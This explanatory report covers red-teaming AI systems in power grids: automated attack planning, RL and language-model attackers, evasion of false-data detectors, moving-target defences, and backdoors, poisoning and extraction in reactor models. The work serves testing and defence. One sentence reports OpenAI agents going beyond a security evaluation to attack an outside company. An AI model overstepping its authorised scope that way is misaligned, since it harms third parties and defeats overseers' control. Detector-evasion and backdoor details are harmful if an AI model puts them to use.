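People are good at noticing weaknesses that nobody asked about. Before Siemens automated its attacks on SPADES, its specialists examined real devices, including a smart meter, a capacitor bank and a small commercial solar and battery system. They judged that the meter's main processor would take considerable effort to crack. The solar system, however, sent unencrypted control data by radio. The team altered this data so that a remote application showed the panels as off when they were producing power, and the batteries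 discharged as a result. Siemens used such findings to estimate how much effort each step would take an attacker.

A script can repeat a fixed attack with almost no effort. It suits retesting a system after a repair or comparing two products, because every system faces the same steps. But it tests only what its author thought of. Both hardware experiments for SPADES used the same attack, which shut down all batteries on one phase. The AI coped well each time, and its main weakness appeared only when Siemens varied the attacks.

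### How Siemens attacked SPADES

SPADES assumes that an attacker has already taken over some of the solar and battery systems in a neighbourhood. To counteract the damage, a reinforcement learning agent adjusts the inverters that the attacker doesn't control. Lawrence Berkeley found this effective with up to about 40% of the inverter capacity under attack, provided the compromised devices were spread fairly evenly over the network. Above that level, too little uncompromised capacity was left to cancel the attack completely.

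Siemens built a program that plans attacks using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The search builds a tree of possible moves, tries out continuations in the grid simulator and spends more time on branches that have led to more damage. A move can gain access to a device or network link, exploit a flaw in a device, or affect the grid, for example by disconnecting solar panels or falsifying data. Each move uses a set amount of a budget, and the attack ends when the budget runs out.

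In a first trial on a network with three solar inverters, the program took about seven hours to plan a 16-step attack. It reached two of the inverters and avoided the control centre, which Siemens had made difficult to attack.

The difficulty points assigned to each attack step influence what such a search finds. Siemens rated the difficulty of gaining access on four scales from 1 to 10 and added the ratings, which gives between 4 and 40 points. For exploiting a flaw, it assigned 100 × e^(4 − ES) points, where ES is an exploitability score from a public rating system. Easier flaws have a higher ES, up to 4, so the easiest gets 100 points and the hardest, with an ES of 0.1, gets about 4,900. Tapping a network link requires no exploit in this scheme. In an attack that Siemens describes on a larger network, the program tapped an exposed link between two routers and falsified data for three controllable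 loads and one solar inverter. That link may be a real weak point, but the scoring also favored attacks on links.

To judge how well the search worked, Siemens generated 504,217 other attacks with the same budget. Simulating them took 504 hours on a supercomputer node with 32 processor cores. The weakest planned attack did more damage than 93% of this sample, and the strongest did more than 99.9%. These percentages measure how good the attacker was, not how well SPADES defended the grid. About 35,000 of the sampled attacks did at least as much damage as the weakest planned one, so a tester who ran the search only once could miss the worst case by a wide margin.

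When Siemens tested SPADES itself, it found combinations of network and devices for which the controller was ineffective. In the published example, the attacker kept changing the settings of the compromised devices, and the voltage imbalance grew despite the controller's adjustments. Lawrence Berkeley concluded that SPADES performs worse when an attack or a network differs from those it was trained on. It recommended training a separate agent for each network or finding ways to make one agent work on many. It published no failure rate, so readers can't tell from the test how common these failures are.

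The laboratory also says that the red team worked without contact with the rest of the project. However, Siemens's reports, in the appendix, describe discussions with Lawrence Berkeley and NRECA about which attacks were reasonable, how to measure success and how to build the attacks into the software. Such contact helps a red team avoid unrealistic attacks, but it also gives the defenders influence over the attacks they will face. The strongest finding is that SPADES fails outside its training cases, and it is more credible because it went against the developers' interests.

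Siemens suggested training the defending AI on the attacks from its search. Chung and Zhang similarly trained their 2026 voltage controller on attacked data, but they altered the controller's readings, while Siemens attacked the devices around the controller.

### Attackers that learn by trial and error

A learned attacker discovers by itself which false data does the most harm. An early example, *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm* (Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues, 2020), describes an RL agent that attacked the controller of a simulated microgrid with a solar panel, a battery and three households. The controller was conventional optimisation software that decided every hour whether to use the battery, based on electricity prices, sunshine and demand for the next 24 hours. The attacker could alter only the battery's reported charge. It practised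 on the same two days 1,000 times, and its reward rose with the households' electricity costs.

The agent learned to report the battery as emptier than it was. The controller had to keep the charge above 75%, so it held back energy it could have used and bought electricity from the grid. The table shows the average cost of the two days for three of the experiment's six starting charges.

| True charge at the start | No attack | False report within 5% of the true charge | Any report from 75% to 100% |
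|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.74 | $3.41 | $3.83 |
| 90% | $1.87 | $2.47 | $4.60 |
| 100% | $1.06 | $1.45 | $4.75 |

Over all six starting charges, the increase ranged from 9% to 348%. The 348% increase amounted to $3.69, and the percentage was so high partly because the undisturbed cost was so low. With a full battery, the attacker added 39 cents under the tight limit on false reports and more than nine times as much under the loose one.

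A much simpler attacker might have done nearly as well. When the battery started full and the agent could report any permitted charge, it reported 76% on average, close to the minimum. A script that always reported 75% would therefore have been a useful comparison. Neal and colleagues call the result intuitive and expect learned attackers to be more useful in complex systems. Tjhay and colleagues' learned attacker faced a more complex problem because it had to choose both when to strike and which of many readings to alter. It did far more harm than random faults.

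In Germany, researchers at the University of Oldenburg and the computing institute OFFIS train an attacker and a defender together. Their operator agent tries to keep voltage and frequency within limits by switching power stations, disconnecting consumers or changing controller settings. A second agent, which they call its "evil twin", tries to destabilise the same simulated grid. Depending on its configuration, it imitates a cyberattack, extreme weather or thousands of smart home devices switching on at once. When one agent improves, the other faces a new problem. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* compares this with AlphaGo, a program that became a champion at the board game Go partly by playing against itself.

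Two utilities, Wiener Netze in Austria and Netze BW in Germany, contributed practical knowledge. In one case, the researchers told the attacker about a street in Vienna where many residents come home and charge their electric cars at about the same time. The attacker quickly learned to use this pattern against the grid, and the operator agent had to find a way to counter it. The team then converted the operator agent's strategy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules that show which sensor reading leads to which action. People can check these rules for coincidences that the agent has mistaken for reliable patterns.

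The university gives no figures on how often the operator agent still fails, and Eric Veith, who leads the group, considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible for now. Training against an opponent also differs from an independent test, because an agent that has played millions of rounds against one twin may have adapted to that twin's behavior. The experience with SPADES suggests testing the agent against an attacker that was not part of its training.

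PNNL is developing an attacker that learns to carry out several steps, first through the computer network and then in the physical process. An emulator of the system provides feedback on whether each step is feasible, and experts can guide the learning. This would combine the network route that Siemens modelled with the trial-and-error learning that Neal and colleagues used. PNNL describes only the approach and its expected benefits.

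### A language model as the attacker

Language models can already operate the software that human red teams use. In the summer of 2025, PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL runs the simulation for CISA. Researchers described an attack in plain language, and Claude turned the description into a chain of actions on the simulated plant's computers, using tools the researchers had prepared. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

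The time saved matters most after a repair, because a red team that needs weeks for one attack may not be able to repeat it after every change to the defences, while a three-hour test can become routine. PNNL's experiment tested the security of the plant's computers, but no AI controlled the water treatment, so the result doesn't show how such an AI would react to false data. Anthropic also does not report how Claude's attacks compared in quality with those of human experts.

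Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer among the most capable models, and Anthropic expects newer ones to help attackers as well as defenders. NLR is developing a tool, Cyber-GOAT, that would run red-team tests on operational technology by itself, based on real attack scenarios. Department of Energy officials say in Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) that AI is already helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid.

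### Containing an AI attacker

The attacker in Neal and colleagues' test could not escape because it could only choose one number an hour. A language-model agent runs commands on computers and can try whatever those computers allow. During one run at PNNL, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known technique with the same result. This was useful in the test, but it also means that a list of prepared tools does not limit what the agent will do.

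*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 account by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The account describes how OpenAI agents went beyond a security evaluation and attacked an outside company. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and wants the most serious ones to be independently investigated.

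The safest arrangement for energy companies is a range with no connection to the live grid or the internet. Commercial language models make this difficult because they usually run on their developer's servers, so at least one connection has to stay open. Testers can restrict that connection to messages between the model and the range, or use a model that runs on their own machines. They also have to clean a digital twin before an AI attacks it, because a twin built from a plant's real configuration files may contain passwords that work in the real plant.

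The log and the off switch should be on a separate system that the attacker can't reach, and staff should restore the range from a clean copy after each run. Tests that involve real equipment need independent relays as well as software barriers. The relays must be able to disconnect the equipment before a wrong command damages it, even if the AI attacker has taken over every computer in the test.

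## What happens when the measurements an AI reads are falsified?

An attacker who falsifies a grid's measurements doesn't need to tamper with the AI that reads them. The false readings must first pass the control room's bad data detection, which they can do if they agree with one another. Researchers have trained AI detectors to catch such readings, but others have found ways to deceive the detectors. Several recent defences keep changing the grid, the detector or the data labels so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

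### Why coordinated false readings pass

In its simplest form, state estimation uses a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid, and e is the meters' small random error. The state is a list of phase angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each point runs ahead of the voltage at a reference point. Power flows along a line when the angles at its ends differ, and the line's reactance determines how much flows for a given difference. Engineers calculate the matrix H, a table of numbers, from the layout of the lines and their reactances. Multiplying H by the angles gives the readings that error-free meters would show.

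The software estimates the angles x̂ that best explain the readings z. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that these angles don't explain. Bad data detection calculates the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose an attacker chooses a list of angle errors, c, and adds the false amounts a = Hc to the readings. The falsified readings are then z + Hc = H(x + c) + e. Meters that had not been tampered with would give the same readings on a grid with angles x + c, so the software estimates x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). The Hc terms cancel, leaving the old residual, z − Hx̂, however large c is. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result in 2009.

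The effect can be seen in a network of three points, A, B and C, connected in a triangle by lines with a reactance of 1. C is the reference point. Three meters measure the flows from A to C, from B to C and from A to B. The rows of H are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. The figures below are illustrative and leave out random error.

| Attack | Three readings | Estimated angles at A and B | Size of residual |
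|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0 |
| First meter raised by 0.02 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.113, 0.047 | 0.0115 |
| First and third meters raised by 0.02 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.04 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.01, only the attack on a single meter would raise an alarm. The coordinated attack also moves the estimate further. With one false meter, the two unaltered meters partly correct the estimated angle at A, but with two false meters the estimate is off by the full 0.02.

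The oldest defence is to protect some of the meters. In the triangle, protecting one isn't enough, because an attacker can still falsify the other two consistently. Protecting two fixes both angles and rules out a coordinated attack. In general, an operator has to protect at least as many readings as there are unknown angles. For a standard 14-node test network, that means at least 13 of the 54 readings simulated in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025). The paper lists tamper-proof controllers and encryption as ways to protect readings, and adds that operators can also verify selected angles independently with phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure them directly. Both options require expensive upgrades.

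### What the attacker needs, and what the attack can do

The cancellation works only if the attacker knows H and can alter every meter with a nonzero entry in Hc. In *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) considered attackers who know the grid only partly or can reach only some meters, and who may block readings as well as falsify them. They found that the attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. But keeping the grid model secret is only a partial defence, because the survey *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes "blind" attacks that need little or no knowledge of the network's layout.

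Real alternating-current grids also follow nonlinear equations, so the false values an attacker needs depend on the grid's state at that moment. The survey counts this as an advantage for the operator. But *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) showed that attackers can get round this by running their own state estimation on a small part of the network. In a simulation with 24 nodes, such attacks could overload a line. Apart from the size of the area under attack, the main obstacle was the need to keep customers' demand from appearing to shift much at the control centre. In the triangle, the coordinated attack makes demand at B appear to double, from 0.02 to 0.04. An operator who compares the estimate with B's usual demand might notice.

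Control centres also check whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or power plant, and schedule generation accordingly. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulated both routines on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes. False data could still cause overloads after equipment failed. Such an attack may do no visible harm for days and then turn an ordinary fault into a serious one, so a test that ends before anything fails would miss it.

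A forecaster that reads false data passes the error on to the schedule, as in the microgrid example. Zografopoulos and colleagues discuss price forecasters only in general terms and do not measure an attack on one, but they explain which errors a test should look for. Missing a coming shortage is worse than forecasting too high on an ordinary day, which mostly wastes money. A test that reports only the average error would not distinguish between the two.

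One recommended defense is to use forecasts that give a range of likely values. If the data fall far outside the range, the system can alert an operator, switch to a more cautious schedule or use a fallback model. An attacker can still keep the false data inside the range, so this defense limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can also target prices directly. The survey describes attacks that make small changes to price signals. Customers and generators respond to the false prices, which widens the gap between generation and consumption. Repeated attacks can lead to overproduction, financial losses and poor power quality.

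### AI detectors and how attackers evade them

An AI detector learns what genuine readings usually look like and doesn't need to check the equations. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network on 5,000 genuine sets of readings and 5,000 with coordinated false data to label each new set as normal or attacked. It can detect attacks that the residual doesn't reveal because a grid in ordinary use takes on only a small share of the states that the equations allow. In their simulations, demand at each node stays between 80% and 120% of its usual value.

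To evade the detector, an attacker adds a second change, δ, so that the control centre receives z + a + δ. Researchers first borrowed methods for choosing δ from image recognition. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each input would push the model towards an error, then shifts every input by the same small amount in its harmful direction. People don't notice these shifts in a photograph, because no equation relates one pixel to the next.

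Meter readings have to be consistent with each other. In the triangle, the first reading must equal the sum of the other two, and changing each reading by the same amount, up or down, always breaks this rule. In an August 2026 report, Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the method on images and on a grid detector. With images, larger steps soon fool the model while the picture still looks much the same. With the grid detector, the success rate stays low while the residual grows steadily, and bad data detection flags the attack before it works reliably. A test that leaves out this physical check will therefore overstate how well this kind of attack works.

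A more capable attacker considers only changes that are consistent with the physics from the start, those of the form δ = Hd. The total falsification is then H(c + d), and the residual again stays the same. The attacker searches for the smallest d that makes the detector classify the measurements as normal. In the nonlinear model, the residual stays approximately the same as long as d is small.

Evading the detector usually costs the attacker some of the intended effect. Researchers track this with the change of attack intensity, the size of the final falsification divided by the size of the original one:

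change of attack intensity = ‖a + δ‖ / ‖a‖

A value near 1 means the attack kept nearly all of its size. If the attacker in the triangle has to halve both false amounts to evade the detector, the value is 0.5, and the estimated angle at A is off by 0.01 instead of 0.02. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, attacks that evade detection more often tend to keep less of their intensity. Chen and colleagues found that the value also fell as the original attack grew, so an attacker who wants a large effect has to give up a larger share of the attack's original size.

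However, the measure compares only sizes. In the triangle, the false amounts (0, 0.02, −0.02) are as large as the original (0.02, 0, 0.02), but they distort the angle at B, not the angle at A. The change of attack intensity would be 1 even though the attacker had missed the target. Testers therefore still need to calculate the resulting line flows or power cuts.

### Changing the detector and the lines

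Developers can harden a detector before they install it, for instance by training it on evasion attacks. Chen and colleagues tried four such defences against an attacker who keeps probing the current version of the detector. The defended detectors correctly classified 90% to 99% of genuine readings and ordinary coordinated attacks, but they detected none of the evasion attacks on any of three test networks. High accuracy on known attacks therefore did not predict how well a detector would perform against this attacker.

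Moving target defence makes the attacker's knowledge outdated. Chen and colleagues combine two versions. In the first, they make ten copies of the detector, randomly change each copy's internal numbers and retrain it on attacks of different sizes. They also train some of the copies on evasion attacks. The ten copies then vote. Because each has a different boundary between normal and attacked readings, an attack tuned to the original detector rarely evades most of them. The operator replaces all ten at intervals.

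The second version changes the grid. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes how earlier researchers used devices on power lines to alter the lines' electrical properties. This changes H, so false data calculated from the old H no longer fit. A small change may not expose an attack. If the operator of the triangle lowers the reactance of the line from A to B by 20%, the third row of H becomes (1.25, −1.25), and the old coordinated attack leaves a residual of about 0.0025. That is a fifth of the residual from one false meter, and random errors could easily hide it. Larger changes expose the attack more clearly but also push power flows away from the cheapest arrangement.

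The table shows how the two versions work on the 14-node network, alone and together.

| Defence | Evasion attacks detected | Increase in generation cost | Computing time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, six of them trained on evasion attacks | 94.2% | none | 64 minutes |
| Large line changes, ordinary bad data detection | over 99% | 1.6% | none |
| Large line changes, one retrained detector | over 99% | 1.6% | 19 seconds |
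| Fairly large line changes, ten detectors | over 99% | 0.96% | 18 minutes |
| Small line changes, ten detectors, one of them trained on evasion attacks | over 99% | 0.1% | 26 minutes |

The last combination is attractive because small line changes alone caught only 9% of the evasion attacks on this network. The operator can prepare the next pool of detectors while the current one runs. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that changing the lines every few hours is often enough to stay ahead of an attacker.

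The 99% figure depends on that estimate. Chen and colleagues calculated the evasion attacks from the original detector and the old H, whereas the hardened detectors that scored zero faced an attacker with up-to-date knowledge. The results show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker's knowledge is out of date, but not how well the combined defence would work against someone who learns the new settings within the hour, for example from an employee. The readings were also synthetic, and Chen and colleagues leave communication delays and other complications of large real grids to future work.

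### Falsified readings that are too clean

In the autumn of 2026, researchers found that checking for unusually small residuals can catch some attacks with far fewer resources. Attackers can use neural networks to generate complete sets of realistic false readings. These networks learn the regular patterns in their training data first and tend to leave out the random meter errors, so the false readings fit the equations better than real ones do and leave a smaller residual. Bad data detection misses them because it only looks for residuals that are too large.

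*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) adds a lower limit to the check. In simulations of networks with 14 and 118 nodes, this two-sided test detected up to 99% of three types of AI-generated attack, while the ordinary check detected at most 5% with a similar rate of false alarms. The new test needs no examples of attacks and uses a number that control centres already calculate.

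*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) extends the idea to grids whose layout changes. The detailed pattern of the residual depends on how the lines connect, but its overall size still separates attacks from genuine readings after the layout changes. This matters because operators routinely switch lines, and a detector trained on one layout may need retraining for the next.

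The lower limit doesn't help against the 2009 attack, in which the attacker adds Hc to live readings. This preserves the readings' random errors and leaves the residual unchanged. An attacker who knows about the limit could also try adding artificial noise to AI-generated readings. A retest should include both attacks.

### Intrusion detectors on the network

Other AI detectors look for intruders in network messages and device logs, sometimes together with electrical measurements. *Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, 2024) tested three such detectors on data from a laboratory power system with two generators and four circuit breakers. The attacks included false commands to open a breaker and changes to relay settings. The simulated attacker was an insider who knew which inputs the detectors used but not which models, and who practised evading them on substitute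 models trained on intercepted data. The table gives the share of cases that each detector classified correctly. Half of the cases were attacks, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | No evasion | All inputs shifted by 0.001 | All inputs shifted by 0.05 | All inputs shifted by 0.45 | Only the most influential inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
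| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Mutua and colleagues wanted a more realistic attacker than those in earlier studies, and an insider who doesn't know the model is plausible. But 116 of the 128 inputs were voltages, currents and other measurements from PMUs, and they didn't test whether the altered values were still physically consistent with one another. The comparison by Zografopoulos and colleagues suggests that a residual check could catch many of the larger changes. The columns for small shifts are therefore the safer guide, and they show XGBoost losing two to seven percentage points.

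*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) describes a more recent test, which used traffic from a substation testbed in Karlsruhe in Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. The attacker knew everything about the two detectors, a random forest and a support vector machine. Using explanation tools, which help operators understand an AI's decisions, the attacker found that the Modbus address and message length mattered most. Changing only these two inputs cut the detection of flooding attacks from 94.8% to 1% for the random forest and to zero for the support vector machine.

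The support vector machine's detection rate for attacks that modified data fell from 88.9% to zero, while the forest's rose from 88.9% to 100%. An operator who ran both detectors and responded to either alarm would have caught all of these attacks, but almost none of the flooding attacks. As Sánchez Collado points out, the test changed the detector's inputs, not real messages. A message with an invalid address or the wrong length might have no effect on a real network.

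Sánchez Collado also tried a moving target defence in which the Modbus address changes at random with each connection. Without an evasion attack, the forest's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the support vector machine's stayed at 100%. Two detectors that learn without labelled attacks became much less accurate, one of them falling from 87% to 47%. Under an evasion attack, the forest's accuracy was 13% and the support vector machine's was zero. The dissertation's key findings list the forest's accuracy under such attacks as about 95%, but the evasion test contradicts this. Randomising one input made the forest rely more on the others, which an attacker can also change.

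Before they were tested against evasion, both detectors missed nearly all attacks in which an intruder sits between two devices and relays their messages. The forest caught 5.6% of them and the support vector machine caught none. Such intruders often begin by claiming another device's address on the local network. Sánchez Collado recommends comparing the address table with a known correct one, which is quick and needs no AI.

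### Shuffling the sensors: the ROAM experiments

ROAM, a defence that researchers led from Florida International University presented in October 2026, hides which sensor each reading came from. It protects PMUs, sensors that report 30 to 60 times a second. A computer that collects their readings swaps the sensors' labels before sending the data to the control centre, which restores the right order. An attacker on the connection who tries to falsify the readings of two particular sensors changes those of two others instead, and the false values are no longer consistent with each other.

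In the triangle example, this helps but doesn't catch every attack. The attacker wants to raise the first and third readings by 0.02 each. If the changes land on the second and third instead, the residual is 0.023, twice that of a single false meter. If they land on the first and second, the readings still fit together and the check finds nothing, although the attack's effect differs from what the attacker planned.

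*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) restores the order of shuffled sensor readings in two ways. The control centre can share a secret seed number with the data collector and reverse the shuffle in under 2 milliseconds. Alternatively, a model can predict what each sensor should read and match the incoming values to the predictions, which takes about 90 milliseconds but needs no shared seed. Every few seconds, an RL agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how many to restore by each method.

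The simulated attacker sees all measurements and knows the limits of bad data detection, but can only change values gradually. Without shuffling, 30.6% of the attacks on the 14-node network stayed hidden. Shuffling every sensor reduced this to 0.9% with the seed, 2% with predictions and 1.3% with a mixture of the two.

If the attacker steals the seed, shuffling a few sensors is worse than shuffling none. With 20% of the sensors shuffled, the hidden share rose to 46.2%, because the control centre restored the order incorrectly and moved false values back to the sensors the attacker was targeting. The mixed method should limit this damage, since the attacker learns nothing from the seed about the sensors restored by prediction, but Haider and colleagues have not yet measured this effect.

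They also trained an attacker by trial and reward. It received the number of sensors the defence had just shuffled and their split between the two methods, but not the new order. The next table compares 50 simulated runs against prepared attacks with 50 against this adaptive attacker. The last column shows how far the restored readings deviated from the true ones at the attacked sensors.

| Test network | Attacker | Hidden attacks | Falsified sensors detected | Deviation of readings |
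|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | prepared | 2.2% | 93.2% | 14.6% |
| 14 nodes | adaptive | 2.6% | 92.5% | 38.2% |
| 57 nodes | prepared | 2.9% | 93.6% | 31.9% |
| 57 nodes | adaptive | 1.8% | 93.8% | 57.8% |
| 118 nodes | prepared | 1.7% | 93.4% | 5.0% |
| 118 nodes | adaptive | 1.1% | 92.1% | 20.6% |

The adaptive attacker hardly changed the share of attacks that stayed hidden, but it made the readings much less accurate. Haider and colleagues put the increase in deviation at up to 2.6 times, but it was fourfold on the largest network. An AI that relied on these readings would have had a distorted picture of the grid even though the defence had exposed nearly every attack.

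The definition of a hidden attack explains part of this. ROAM counts a false value as hidden only if it reaches its intended sensor and the check misses it. A false value that reaches the wrong sensor counts as exposed even if nobody notices it. In the run with a stolen seed and every sensor shuffled, the check found only 8.5% of the falsified sensors, but the hidden share was 5.5%. A utility comparing such products should therefore ask for the detection rate and the deviation as well as the hidden share. The RL agent bases its decisions on the estimated state of the grid, so an attacker may be able to mislead the defence itself by falsifying what it observes, as with other RL controllers.

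Haider and colleagues then moved the trained agent, without retraining, to a hardware-in-the-loop test with a simulated 118-node grid, 18 virtual PMUs and one real one. By the end of the session, the detection rate had reached 83.2%, about ten points below the simulations, and the defence had neutralised 290 of 342 falsified data frames. A new order took effect after 78 milliseconds on average and 383 at worst, within the three-second cycle, which shows that the method is fast enough for real equipment. The detection rate comes from a single session with one coordinated attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would detect other attacks.

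ROAM also assumes that the attacker can't work out the new order within one data frame, which lasts at most 33 milliseconds. Haider and colleagues support this assumption by noting that their own matching takes 17 to 92 milliseconds. An attacker with better software or a faster computer might do it in time, but the threat model excludes such attackers.

### A hidden signature in the voltage

These measurement defences all suit an operator who has a model of the grid. The company that runs a virtual power plant often has no model of the local network, because the network belongs to the utility. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for this case. The company secretly makes small changes to the power output of some of its devices and checks whether the expected voltage changes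 appear at others. It learns from earlier responses how strongly the voltage should react, so it doesn't need H.

The defence makes secret changes that leave a signature in live voltage readings. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the size and timing of these changes, weighing better detection against the disturbance they cause. If an attacker replays old readings, the signature of the latest changes is missing. An attacker who adds a constant error to live readings could leave the signature intact, so tests of this defence should include that attack too. Algikar and colleagues tested the method on simulated local networks with 13 and 123 nodes and report that it also detected attacks after the network's layout changed.

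## What happens when the training data or the model is tampered with?

False measurements mislead an AI only as long as the attacker keeps supplying them, but poisoned training data changes the model, which then keeps making errors until someone retrains it on clean data. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a chosen pattern appears, or copy the model without changing it. Researchers have tried all of these attacks on energy models since 2022, but they calculated the effect on the grid only in the later experiments.

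### How the attacks work

Many fault detectors learn from records labelled "normal" or "fault". In label flipping, the attacker swaps some of these labels but leaves the measurements unchanged, so checking the measurements does not reveal the tampering. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that needs control of only a small fraction of the training data.

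Suppose 50 of 1,000 training records show faults, and 20 of those show overheating transformers. An attacker who relabels these 20 records as normal changes 2% of the labels. If the detector learns to treat overheating as normal but makes no other errors, it still scores 98% on a clean test set with the same mix, yet it misses 40% of the faults. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that unusual test errors can reveal label flipping. In this example, the test error rate is only 2%, and it would appear to be zero if the test labels came from the same corrupted database.

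Other kinds of poisoning change the measurements in the training data or, for an RL agent, the reward signal. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates altered measurements in demand forecasting by raising a random share of past demand values by a set percentage. A model trained on such data tends to forecast too much demand. An attacker who lowered the values instead would cause the more dangerous error of forecasting too little.

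A backdoor can defeat defences that work against false measurements. In the microgrid example, the AI compared its load meter with a second measurement and ignored differences of up to 3%. Suppose the supplier's model contains a backdoor triggered by a certain sequence of 1% rises and falls in the readings. The check ignores these changes, and the model forecasts 500 kW instead of 600 kW. The battery then keeps only its reserve of 100 kWh, and customers go without 300 kWh. That is more than twice the shortfall that readings 10% too low caused before the repair, because the backdoor lets a small change in the readings cause a large error in the forecast.

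Model extraction needs only inputs and the model's outputs for them. In a related attack, the attacker tries to learn about the training data. Models often fit the records they were trained on better than new ones, so an unusually small error on a household's consumption data suggests that the data was in the training set. Other methods may let an attacker reconstruct parts of the training data, which could reveal when people are at home.

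| Attack | When the attacker needs access | What an ordinary accuracy test shows | What a simulation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Before or during training | Lower accuracy, if the test labels are clean | Retrain with flipped labels and count missed faults by type |
| Other data poisoning | Before or during training | Larger errors, if the test data are clean | Retrain on altered data and simulate the resulting decisions |
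| Backdoor | Before delivery, and again in operation to supply the trigger | Almost nothing | Run the same days with and without the trigger |
| Model extraction | In operation | Nothing | Train a copy on a limited number of answers, then use it to attack the original |
| Inference about training data | In operation | Nothing | Mix training records with new ones and measure how well an attacker can tell them apart |

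A backdoor is hard to test for because the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Testers can plant their own backdoor to see whether the company's checks find it. They can also search for small input changes that greatly change the schedule, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is clean.

### Idaho's reactor experiments of 2022

Idaho National Laboratory tried several of these attacks in 2022 with Georgia Tech and Idaho State University. Spirito and colleagues studied models for small reactors that would run remotely and largely by themselves. Undergraduates did most of the technical work, so the results come from early attempts and are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do today.

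The models had to recognise transients, which are departures from steady operation such as a failed coolant pump or a ruptured steam line. The training data came from two simulators of pressurised-water reactors. Asherah, which the University of São Paulo developed under an International Atomic Energy Agency project, supplied examples of steady and disturbed operation. The more detailed Generic Pressurized Water Reactor (GPWR) supplied eleven kinds of transient. The team moved its testbed to GPWR because Asherah was unstable and hard to connect to other systems.

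In the planned control system, one model would compare the whole plant with normal operation. Other models would examine a suspicious component, such as a steam generator, and forecast its output. A final model would choose whether to continue, change the temperature or shut down. Even without an attack, the best steam generator classifier on GPWR data had a 4.39% chance of mistaking a transient for steady operation.

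Extraction worked well on the simpler models. Copies of a classifier for GPWR transients gave the same answer as the original at least 98% of the time, although the attacker also knew which software had built the original. Another GPWR classifier only distinguished steady operation from transients. An attacker who did not know its model type could copy it almost perfectly with 625 records and at most five minutes of computing.

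Neural networks were harder to copy. The best copy of a network that recognized handwritten digits matched 96% of its answers, and copies of a second network, which continued artificial sine waves, were mediocre. Spirito and colleagues conclude that a more complex model can help deter extraction, but that protecting the data is much more effective. The first conclusion is weak because neither network used reactor data, so the difference in difficulty may come from the task.

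To plant the backdoor, which the study calls a Trojan, the team retrained a neural network on 200 Asherah records, half of them with a trigger that altered 12 of the 97 readings. In one version, the trigger made the model report a transient, which could cause a needless shutdown. In the other, it made the model report steady operation, which could hide a real emergency. At first, the attack succeeded in about 75% of runs for the first version and 50% for the second. After the team corrected an error in its method, the attack succeeded in all 12 further runs of the first version and all 6 of the second, and the model remained accurate on ordinary data.

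The team then varied which readings the trigger altered, which made little difference, and how many. With one to four altered readings, the attack was unreliable and the model became less accurate on ordinary data, which an accuracy test could reveal. With five or six, the attack was reliable and hard to notice. However, the team tested it only on data from the training set and did not check whether a reactor could physically produce the altered readings. When the team tried the method on pictures in ten categories, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell noticeably. A backdoor may therefore be harder to hide in a model that distinguishes many transients than in one that gives only two answers.

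In the label-flipping experiment, the first model was only 72% accurate before the attack and gave no clear result. A second model, which classifies each record by its nearest neighbours in the training data, became steadily less accurate as the attacker flipped more labels. On a small practice data set, accuracy fell on new data but stayed constant on the training data, so a developer who checked only the training figures would not have noticed a problem.

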